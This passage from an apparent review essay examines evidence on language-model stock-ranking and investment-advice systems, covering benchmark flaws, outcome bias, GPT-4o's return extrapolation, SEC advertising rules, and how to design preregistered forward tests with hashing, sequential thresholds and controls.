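The effect may be smaller than it appears. A simple ranking by past returns had an IC of 0.032, almost as high as the complete system's, although it varied much more from day to day. Liu and colleagues don't test how much of the final score's IC remains after controlling for momentum and other factors, and they acknowledge that the language model's training data may include events from the test period. The agents' low IC suggests that they weren't simply recalling which stocks went up, but a detailed history of a company could help the model recall what came next.

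The researchers fixed the system's settings as of the end of 2023 on the simulated calendar, but they designed it later, when they could know which kinds of stocks had done well in 2024 and 2025. A forward test would show whether the results depend on that hindsight. It would be faster than a forward test of monthly theses, because daily scores and five-day returns give about 50 separate periods a year. If the ICIR of 0.29 held up in periods that don't overlap, the test would reach 80% power in a little under two years.

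### News, accounts, prices or the economy?

The evidence that trading agents gain from what they read is strongest so far for price data, though it is thin. Miyazaki and colleagues removed one agent at a time from their system for trading shares in large Japanese companies and reran 27 months of trading. Results got worse when they removed the agent that analyses price patterns, but removing the agent for news, company accounts or the economy caused no apparent loss.

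*Alpha-R1* (2025) describes a language model trained to choose among trading signals as market conditions change. Removing price trends from its input cut the annual return by 19.0 percentage points on US stocks and 12.6 on Chinese ones, and removing news cut it by 13.2 and 8.8. The news was about the market and helped the model decide what kind of signal to trust. The test covered only 2025.

These experiments measure what a source adds to all the others. If a company's shares jump after a good announcement, the news agent and the price agent both pick it up, and the developer can remove either one without losing much. News can therefore be the reason prices moved and still be dispensable when prices are available. But a developer who already has price data should expect little extra from headlines.

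Most economic news affects all companies at once, so economic analysis can help rank stocks only if the system works out which companies gain and which lose, for example from higher interest rates. In Liu and colleagues' system, the economic agent can scale a stock's score up or down by at most 25%, depending on how strongly the stock reacts to the market, so it can't turn a positive score negative.

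Company accounts matter most for an investment thesis, but these studies provide the least evidence about them. Neither Wang nor Zhu and colleagues gave their agents any accounts in their tests. Liu and colleagues included an agent for accounts but did not test it separately. Only Miyazaki and colleagues tested the effect of removing accounts, and 27 monthly returns are too few to detect anything but a large effect. Accounts also change just four times a year, so their value may show up over longer periods than the week or month that most of these researchers measured.

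## Does sound-looking advice mean good returns?

Readers can judge how well a thesis is argued on the day it appears, but its forecast takes a month to test. Grading the argument can't replace that test, because a good writer can usually make a case for either side. Suppose a retailer's shares cost 9 times its yearly profit, while its competitors' shares cost 15 times theirs. One writer argues that the shares are cheap and recommends buying. Another argues that investors have good reason to expect profits to fall, and recommends selling. Both theses have the facts right and are logically sound, so a fair grader might give each 4 out of 5. Those grades would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to buy.

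### Grading the argument

Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, scored both the reasoning and the result. Their benchmark, InvestLogicBench2026, contains 201,247 investment theses from 151 fund managers and online commentators. In the main test, a model receives an investor's profile and recent events, writes a thesis and chooses a trade. A judge model, such as GPT-5, gives up to 5 points for event coherence (how closely the thesis sticks to the events supplied) and up to 5 for logical plausibility. The scores are then:

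reasoning = (event coherence + logical plausibility) / 2

outcome = 0.7 × profit score + 0.3 × win-rate score

overall = reasoning + outcome

The profit and win-rate scores compare the model with the human investor, and a model that does at least as well gets the maximum score of 5.

| Model | Average profit | Win rate | Logical plausibility | Event coherence | Overall (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
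| DeepSeek-V3 | +16.7% | 72% | 4.1 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | +7.7% | 51% | 4.2 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | +5.4% | 46% | 3.9 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | +3.8% | 40% | 4.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

The plausibility scores are almost identical, although the win rates range from 40% to 72%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 both scored 4.1 and had the best and worst results. Qwen3-Max had the most plausible arguments but the lowest event coherence, meaning its theses had little to do with the news it was given. It still came second on profit, so event coherence doesn't track profit reliably either, though four models are too few to establish a pattern.

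Jiang and colleagues conclude that there is an "investment logic gap" between models and human experts, but their figures make its size hard to determine. They put the models' reasoning at 1.8 out of 5, but that is only GPT-5's score for event coherence. The reasoning scores calculated from the table range from 2.5 to 3.45. They also write that four of five models earned perfect outcome scores, but the table has only four models, and all their overall scores are too low for that. GPT-5's overall score of 3.1 is even lower than the formulas allow, because its reasoning score is 2.95 and its 40% win rate adds at least 0.6, even if the human investor won every time.

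An example from Jiang and colleagues shows why a single result can't validate an argument. The models received the profile of Cathie Wood, a US fund manager known for technology stocks, and chose trades based on events around 4 October 2025. Wood's own trade, gold and US government bonds, gained 3.5%. Qwen cited progress on a Chinese canal and recommended a Chinese stock that it argued would benefit from the extra freight. Jiang and colleagues present the models' choices as failures to separate important news from noise, yet this stock gained 11.2%, more than any other trade in the example.

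GPT-5's loss of 15.7% is probably an error. GPT-5 and Claude both bought the Japanese TOPIX index, and Claude's trade, which ended a week later, gained 0.7%. For both figures to be right, the index would have had to rise 19% in that week.

### Graders who know the ending

Graders who know whether a decision made money tend to judge its reasoning by the result, which psychologists call outcome bias. Jiang and colleagues risked this bias when they reviewed the decisions from a seven-week trading competition with simulated money that began on 19 November 2025. DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7%, and GPT-5 lost 1.0%, while the S&P 500 gained about 4.3%. The researchers credited DeepSeek with "advanced strategic timing" and concluded that GPT-5 and Claude had sold too early because they followed the consensus. If the market had kept falling in December, the same early sales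 could have looked prudent. Seven weeks is far too short to separate timing skill from luck.

A judge model can have the same bias even when the returns are hidden from it, as can the thesis writer. If the judge's training data run to 2026, it may rate a 2023 thesis recommending Nvidia as more convincing because those data cover Nvidia's later success.

The investor who asked for the thesis also judges it, and often already has an opinion. Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) found in *The double-edged mind* that people can prompt a chatbot to validate beliefs they want to hold, even if the chatbot is not biased. Someone who asks why a stock is a good buy will probably get a well-argued answer, and may mistake it for independent confirmation.

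### Good reasons for a bad forecast

A model can also give plausible reasons for a systematic mistake. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to rank the stocks in 1,283 past contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the next week. They gave GPT-4o each stock's weekly returns for the previous 12 weeks, without company names. They then estimated how GPT-4o's rankings, the average human rankings, and the stocks' actual returns in the following week each depended on those past returns.

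rank or return = constant + β₁ × latest week's return + β₂ × previous week's return + … + error

A positive β means that stocks with higher returns in that week ranked higher or went on to earn more. Both people and GPT-4o extrapolated, expecting recent winners to keep winning. People gave the latest week about three times as much weight as the week before, and GPT-4o gave it more than ten times as much. But recent winners tended to do worse the next week, so both GPT-4o's rankings and the human rankings were negatively related to later returns.

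GPT-4o also extrapolated when it had price charts instead of numbers, when the researchers added company figures such as earnings and debt, and in simulated contests from after its training cutoff. In another test, the researchers gave GPT-4o simulated monthly returns and asked whether the whole market would rise or fall over the next six months. In some series, gains tended to continue (a correlation of 0.9 from month to month), and in others they tended to reverse (−0.9). The latest month had a weight of 6.6 in GPT-4o's forecasts for the first kind of series and 5.9 for the second, so GPT-4o projected the latest move forward almost as strongly when gains tended to reverse.

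Better prompts helped only a little. With actual market returns, the weight on the latest month was 9.17. Adding a summary of research on this mistake to the prompt lowered it to 6.21, while a general instruction to avoid human biases had little effect.

In its explanations, GPT-4o mostly cited recent gains as a sign of upward momentum. That would look reasonable in an investment thesis, and it can be right over longer periods, since stocks that did well over the past year have often kept outperforming. But GPT-4o relied most on the latest week, and very recent moves tend to reverse, which is why the standard momentum factor leaves out the latest month.

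These results come from an older model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro made similar market forecasts, but today's models may extrapolate less. A thesis-writing system also gives the model much more text, which could weaken the effect of past returns.

### Stated confidence

GPT-4o's stated confidence in its rankings averaged 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the stocks it ranked higher tended to earn lower returns. Chen and colleagues found that taking the stated confidence into account did not make the forecasts more accurate. Confidence levels are easy to check once the outcomes are known. If a system gives 73% confidence to each of 200 predictions that a stock will beat the universe, about 146 of those predictions should be correct.

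The researchers did a similar check on 485 forecasts of individual stocks' returns over the next month. GPT-4o gave a range for each stock that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but only 69.3% of the ranges did. Ranges taken directly from the stocks' past returns would have contained it 78.0% of the time. The size of GPT-4o's shortfall is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues reported 76.9% for the model in a February 2025 draft, using a sample of 10,000.

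GPT-4o was also too optimistic. It forecast an average return of 2.0% for the next month, although the average past return in its data was 1.38%. When the researchers asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, its forecasts averaged 4.11%, which would compound to about 62% a year if it were steady.

### Useful advice without stock picking

A model that can't pick stocks can still help investors by advising them to spread money across many companies, keep fees low and save regularly. These practices help without a forecast of which stock will do best.

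In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 investor profiles that differed in attitude to risk, home country, interest in sustainability, gender and investment experience. The models generally suggested suitable levels of risk, and larger models responded more to the differences between investors. The researchers found no gender discrimination, but some results were consistent with home bias, a preference for investments from the investor's own country.

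The recommended portfolios performed about as well historically as professionally managed ones. This is not evidence of foresight, because a model can choose investments that have already done well. If someone asks for a portfolio in 2025 and the model includes Nvidia, the stock's gains over the previous five years will improve the portfolio's historical record, even though they came before the investor bought it.

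*One Size Fits None* is more sceptical about suitability. Its researchers had GPT-4o advise 1,000 synthetic clients, then used machine learning to work out how it chose. They concluded that the model relied on simple rules, much like a decision tree. Both studies could be right, because a rule such as "more bonds for cautious clients" makes the advice respond to risk tolerance but gives the same portfolio to a cautious client with large debts and one with a generous pension.

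People may also leave out important facts when they ask for advice. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) therefore asked a representative sample of adults to write their own prompts about spending and investing. They then simulated the lifetimes of people who followed the answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. MIT Sloan's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports that the models encourage sound financial behaviour but fall short on subtler aspects of saving and investing. This method tests financial planning, and its results don't depend on whether the models can predict which stocks will do well.

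### What investors did with the advice

*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) linked investors' conversations with an AI assistant to their trades. The data come from Mezzi, a US wealth-management platform that introduced the assistant, based on ChatGPT and Gemini, in November 2024. Investors started using it at different times, so Baldinger could compare changes in adopters' purchases with changes in other investors' purchases over the same months.

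Adoption raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. In *Your Portfolio on AI*, Gupta (2026), who supervised the research, describes this as index funds' share of new purchases rising about 23% from its earlier average. Together, the two figures imply that the share rose from about 33% to 41%.

Baldinger also estimated the "return loss", the expected return investors give up by being poorly diversified. Suppose a broad fund has an expected return of 5% a year above cash and a volatility of 15%, and an investor holds a few stocks with an expected return of 6% above cash and a volatility of 24%. By borrowing to buy more of the fund, the investor could take the same risk and expect 5% × 24 / 15 = 8% above cash, so the return loss is two percentage points a year.

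Adopting the assistant reduced the return loss by an average of 43 basis points, or about $215 a year on a $50,000 portfolio. For the least diversified portfolios, the reduction was 101 basis points. These are estimates based on expected returns and risk, so investors may not have earned that much more.

Some investors may have adopted the assistant because they already planned to diversify. A change to the assistant helps address this, because investors didn't choose its timing. In December 2025, Mezzi rewrote the assistant's standing instructions to encourage recommendations of specific investments, and it reversed the change in January. The share of answers that explicitly recommended buying something rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. Funds' share of purchases rose by 8 percentage points, then fell by 8. Most of the recommendations were for funds unless the investor had asked about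 a particular stock, which explains why more recommendations led to more fund purchases. This is good evidence that the advice changed what investors bought, but the instructions changed for everyone at once, and year-end tax planning could have contributed.

The results come from people who chose to join one platform and link their accounts to it, so other investors may respond differently. Baldinger was an unpaid contractor for Mezzi and reports no financial interest in it.

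Mezzi's assistant gave very different advice from the undiversified stock portfolios that Carlin and colleagues collected for *AI managed household portfolios*. This is probably partly because some of the prompts in that paper asked the models to beat an index, while Mezzi's users asked about many aspects of their finances and the assistant could see what they already owned.

More than half of the assistant's recommendations were for a single fund, Vanguard's VTI, a sensible default that holds almost the whole US stock market at very low cost. However, the effect of the new instructions suggests that a platform could steer customers toward expensive products by rewriting a few lines.

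### What US advisers may advertise

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) restricts how investment advisers can advertise the performance of such systems. Under its marketing rule, which advisers have had to follow since November 2022, hypothetical performance means results that none of the adviser's actual portfolios achieved. This includes backtests, model portfolios and projected returns. An adviser that advertises them must:

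- have policies to ensure that the results are relevant to the likely finances and goals of the intended audience;
- give enough information to understand the criteria and assumptions behind them;
- give enough information to understand their risks and limitations.

When it adopted the rule, the SEC wrote that advisers generally could not meet these conditions in advertisements for a mass audience. The rule also requires advisers to have a reasonable basis for believing they can substantiate any material factual claim if the SEC asks. In March 2025, SEC staff relaxed how advisers must account for fees when they show the results of only part of a portfolio, but did not remove the conditions on hypothetical performance.

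The rule doesn't set a statistical standard. An adviser doesn't have to show that a backtest's t-statistic exceeds 2 or correct it for the number of prompts tried. However, failing to disclose a serious flaw could make the advertisement misleading.

In March 2024, the SEC announced settlements with two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about AI. Delphia had claimed to use client data in machine-learning models that guided its investments, but it had not built that capability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty and Global Predictions paid $175,000, both without admitting or denying the findings. Both cases mainly concerned whether the companies had the technology they advertised, so the settlements offer little guidance on how much evidence an adviser needs before claiming that a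 working system can predict returns.

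## How should a new claim be validated?

The most convincing evidence for a new claim is a forward test whose rules were public before it began. Results are hard to compare without fixed rules. Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, audited 30 studies of trading with language models because the studies differed so much in how they dated their data, timed their trades and counted costs.

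### Before the test

The researcher should file a plan with a public registry such as the Open Science Framework, which records the date and keeps the original version. For a monthly system, the plan might contain:

| Choice | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 467 large US companies on a dated list, with a rule for takeovers | Dropping stocks that did badly |
| Dates | First Friday of each month, or the next trading day if the market is closed, as on 1 January 2027 | Picking favourable months |
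| Entry price | The official opening price on that day | Counting price moves that came before anyone could trade |
| Horizon | Until the open on the next thesis date | Overlapping returns, or a choice among several horizons |
| Score | Mean of five answers from 0 to 100 | Changing how text becomes a number |
| Primary measure | Mean date-level IC, with a two-sided test at the 5% level | Reporting the best of several measures |
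| Benchmark | The universe in equal amounts | Switching to an index that did worse |
| Costs | 10 basis points for each purchase or sale | Assuming cheaper trades afterwards |
| Stopping date | After 36 monthly returns | Stopping on a lucky streak |

The benchmark and costs are for a secondary test of whether the top tenth of stocks beats the universe. If the claim is that the system ranks stocks, a good result on this test would not make up for an IC near zero.

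Small gaps in a test plan matter. Dehkordi and colleagues registered a forward test of their news-reading models on 29 October 2026, but its window began on 22 October. Five trading days had already passed, although the researchers had not yet collected any news from those days. They also left the end date open by saying only that the test would last at least three months.

The plan should also list the exact model versions, prompts, document sources and random seeds. Commercial models often give different answers even with the same seed, so the researcher should store the answers and the documents as well. In Wang's benchmark for trading agents, each record contains every reply from the model and the hashes of the data files, so anyone can recompute the result without calling the model again. Wang replayed all 91 runs this way and recovered every recorded trade.

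A short trial run can show whether the scores can affect the result. Mohanty (2026), in *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting*, had a language model rate how important each day's headlines were for the stock market, to improve forecasts of the next day's risk. Mohanty paid for 856 daily ratings before fitting the forecasting formulas on data from 2022. The ratings had a weight of zero in all four fitted formulas, so they could not change any forecast. A thesis-writing system would have a similar problem if its last step labelled almost every stock "hold".

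### Proving when a thesis existed

On each thesis date, the researcher should store all the theses and scores in one file and publish its hash before trading opens. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file by a standard formula such as SHA-256, which turns any text into 64 characters. For "hello" they begin with 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to change the file and keep the same hash.

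The theses can stay private until the month is over. When the researcher releases the file, readers compute its hash and compare it with the published one. If the two match, the file has not changed, because turning even a single "hold" into a "buy" would have produced a different hash.

A matching hash doesn't show when the researcher wrote the file, because anyone can compute a hash after the returns are known. An independent timestamp service solves this by adding the time to the hash and signing both. Mohanty kept the hashes of the study's plan internally and so calls the study "hash-frozen" rather than preregistered.

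*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), a study of how to make language models smaller, relied on the dates recorded by Git, a program that tracks changes to files. The paper calls such a date an "immutable mark", but Git takes the date from the user's own computer, and users can rewrite the history of a private copy. The date becomes much stronger evidence once an outside website has received the file. The researchers also designed a program to block publication of any result without an earlier plan, but they apparently never switched it on.

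Timestamps don't stop a vendor from releasing only the best of several sets of theses, so the registration should name a single official series. Each monthly file should include a hash of the previous month's file so that readers can tell if a month is missing.

### During the test

The system should score every stock on every date, including the ones it would hold or sell. Otherwise readers can't tell whether its buys did better than its holds. It should also score each stock several times to reduce random variation.

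The researcher also needs a rule for failed answers, because failures may not be random. A company in trouble might publish longer filings, and the model might run out of space more often when analysing them. Dropping those companies would remove some of the test's most informative cases. A simple rule is to retry once and, if that fails, give the stock the middle score.

Any retries of failed requests should finish before returns are known. Mohanty allowed one retry for answers that hit the length limit. Of 865 daily requests, 50 failed at first. Of those, 44 qualified for a retry and 41 succeeded, and Mohanty left the remaining nine days blank. In the earlier 2022 test, however, Mohanty reran 16 failed answers after seeing the market result. The rule permitted this, and the reruns happened to weaken the result.

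The researcher should record any change of plan in a dated log. Dehkordi and colleagues planned to exclude commercial models that recognised more than 40% of companies from news with the names removed. All six models they screened exceeded that limit, but they kept three and recorded the change, so readers know to treat those results with more caution.

### Looking at the results early

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good raises the false-positive rate. A useless system's average IC drifts above and below zero by chance, and each check is another opportunity to find it high. If such a system is tested once, at the end, the chance of a significant result in either direction is 5%. With checks after 12, 24 and 36 months, the chance is about 11%, and with monthly checks it is nearly 30%.

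A sequential test allows planned checks by making the early ones harder to pass. The O'Brien-Fleming method, which is common in medical trials, uses thresholds of 3.47, 2.45 and 2.00 for three equally spaced checks, instead of 1.96 each time. If the monthly IC has a standard deviation of 0.10, the mean IC has to reach these levels:

| Check after | Ordinary threshold | Sequential threshold |
|---|---|---|
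| 12 months | 0.057 | 0.100 |
| 24 months | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 36 months | 0.033 | 0.033 |

The overall false-positive rate stays at 5%, and the final threshold is almost the same as it would be without the early checks. In practice, the thresholds should be slightly higher because the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few months.

Other methods let the researcher check the results every month, with no fixed end date. Suppose the researcher starts with an imaginary dollar and each month bets 36% of the current total, at even odds, that the IC will be positive. If positive and negative ICs are equally likely, the bets neither gain nor lose on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore stop as soon as the total reaches $20 and reject luck as the explanation at the 5% level. If the true mean IC is 0.047, reaching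 $20 would typically take about 45 months, partly because the bets depend only on whether each IC is positive, not on its size.

### Controls

A positive IC shows that the scores contain information, but not where it comes from. Each of these controls rules out a different source:

| Control | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| A score based on the past year's return | What the theses add to momentum |
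| Recent changes in analysts' earnings forecasts | What the system adds to the work of human analysts |
| One prompt with the same model and documents | What the team of agents adds |
| The same theses shuffled between companies | What is specific to the company |
| Theses written without one input, such as accounts | What that input adds to the others |

For the first two, the researcher can compute an incremental IC. These controls take little work and can show that a language model adds little to a simpler method. Dehkordi and colleagues tested a strategy that bought the stocks whose prices were furthest below a language model's estimate of their value. It shared 92% of its positions with a simple rule that bought the day's losers and sold its winners, so the language model had almost no influence on the trades. In Mohanty's study, a plain count of headlines improved one of the four risk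 forecasts but made two others worse. The language model's ratings improved none, even after Mohanty changed the formulas so that the ratings could affect them.

The researcher should collect as many answers from the single prompt as from the full system, and average both sets. Otherwise the agents may outperform the single prompt only because averaging made their scores less noisy.

Shuffling works best within a sector. On each date, the researcher gives each bank's thesis and score to another bank, and does the same within every other sector. If the real IC is 0.05 and the average shuffled IC is 0.04, most of the ranking skill comes from choosing sectors, and only about 0.01 comes from distinguishing between companies in the same sector. The test should use the monthly differences between the two ICs.

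A related placebo swaps documents between companies before the system writes its theses, as Wang did with headlines. If the resulting theses rank stocks just as well, the system is probably relying on something other than the documents, such as price data or information about the company from the model's training.

The controls that need a language model should run on the same dates as the main system, because a later rerun might use a model trained on data that includes the outcomes.

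They also reliably detect only large effects. Suppose the full system's monthly IC and the IC without accounts have a correlation of 0.8. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of about 0.063, and a 36-month test has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.03. If the full system's average IC is 0.047, removing the accounts would have to eliminate more than 60% of it for the test to have that chance of detecting the loss.

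### A worked design

The example plan covers 467 stocks over 36 months. If the monthly IC has a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the mean is 0.10 / √36 = 0.0167. The power formula multiplies this by 2.8, so the test has an 80% chance of detecting a mean IC of 0.047.

At a monthly volatility of 8%, an IC of 0.047 would mean the top tenth of stocks beats the universe by about 0.66% a month before costs. Smaller effects could also be valuable, but the test would probably miss them. It has a 44% chance of detecting an IC of 0.03 and a 22% chance of detecting one of 0.02. With only about 74 stocks, the detectable IC would rise to 0.07.

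The confidence interval determines which IC values a null result excludes. If the measured mean IC is 0.01, the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.04, which excludes an IC of 0.05 but not 0.03. A measured mean IC of 0.03 is also not significant, but its interval runs from about zero to 0.06, so it excludes very little.

Neither result would rule out skill at predicting returns for small companies or over a year instead of a month, and neither would show that a different model or prompt would fail.

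A positive result would also be limited, because three years may not include a full market cycle. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* recommends testing over at least one full cycle, with both rising and falling prices.

### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest before the training cutoff | The system is worth testing further | The model may remember the outcomes |
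| Backtest after the training cutoff | The scores ranked stocks in that period | The researcher may have tried many versions, and the period is usually short |
| Registered forward test | The registered system ranked stocks better than chance on those dates | The skill may not last or survive trading costs |
| Audited account after costs | This portfolio earned this return | The return may come from luck or factor exposure |

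*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* shows why the first two rows are separate. Naming the stock raised the alpha of a Gemini-based agent by 30.3 basis points per earnings announcement before the training cutoff, but lowered it by 22.0 basis points afterward. A poor result before the cutoff still counts against a system.

An audited account isn't necessarily better evidence of skill than a registered forward test. An auditor can confirm that the trades took place and the fees are correct, but not that the manager's theses caused the profit. The account also produces only one return a month from a small group of stocks, and its owner may have closed other accounts that lost money. Investors assessing a claim that the theses earn a profit through stock selection should look for both a registered test of the scores and an audited account that followed those scores from the start.

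### A three-year test of models that last months

Vendors replace their models every few months, so few commercial models will still be current after 36 months. The researcher has to decide at the start whether to test a model, a pipeline or a provider.

A test of a model uses one unchanged version for the whole period. This is possible with an open-weight model, because the researcher can store a copy, but the model will be badly out of date by the end. A test of a pipeline keeps the prompts, documents and scoring rules fixed and replaces the model on a schedule. A test of a provider uses whatever the company currently offers. *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, by Chen and Pu, always used the latest version of one company's model.

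Researchers sometimes don't know which model answered. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk list the model versions they used for ten months of forecasts, but Perplexity can send each question to a different model and doesn't disclose which one. Dehkordi and colleagues checked for hidden changes by repeating earlier requests and comparing the answers. The check signaled a change in one commercial model even though its version had not changed, and they continued under a rule they added to their log. A plan should include a rule for handling such signals from the start.

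If the vendor withdraws a model, the test can continue with a replacement, provided the plan names the successor or the way to choose it. Replacing a model because the last six months went badly is a new trial, and the 36 months should start again.

Pooling the results of several versions assumes that their average skill is what matters. Suppose three versions run for 12 months each, with true mean ICs of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09. The average is 0.047, so the pooled test would probably be significant, even though the first version was nearly useless. That result would support a claim about the pipeline over those three years, but a customer who buys the fourth version also has to assume that it resembles the earlier ones. This assumption would be hard to check, because with 12 months per version, a comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in mean IC only if the difference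 is at least 0.11.

Comparing periods can also make an easier market look like a better model. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found that DeepSeek's average monthly excess return rose from 0.64% in the first part of their test to 3.2% in the second, and they attribute the general improvement to model updates. But DeepSeek's monthly results typically varied by about five percentage points, so if each part lasted five months, the rise was smaller than its standard error.

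Running the old and new versions side by side for a few months tests both in the same market. The researcher can also correlate their scores on the first day, before any returns arrive. If the correlation is 0.95, the versions are making nearly the same picks, and pooling their results is reasonable. If it is 0.4, the new version is effectively a different system and needs its own test.

The researcher can also shorten the test by adding a second market, such as Japan. If the monthly ICs in the two markets have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.3, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.08. The test could then detect an average IC of 0.047 in about 23 months instead of 36, but the claim would have to cover both markets.
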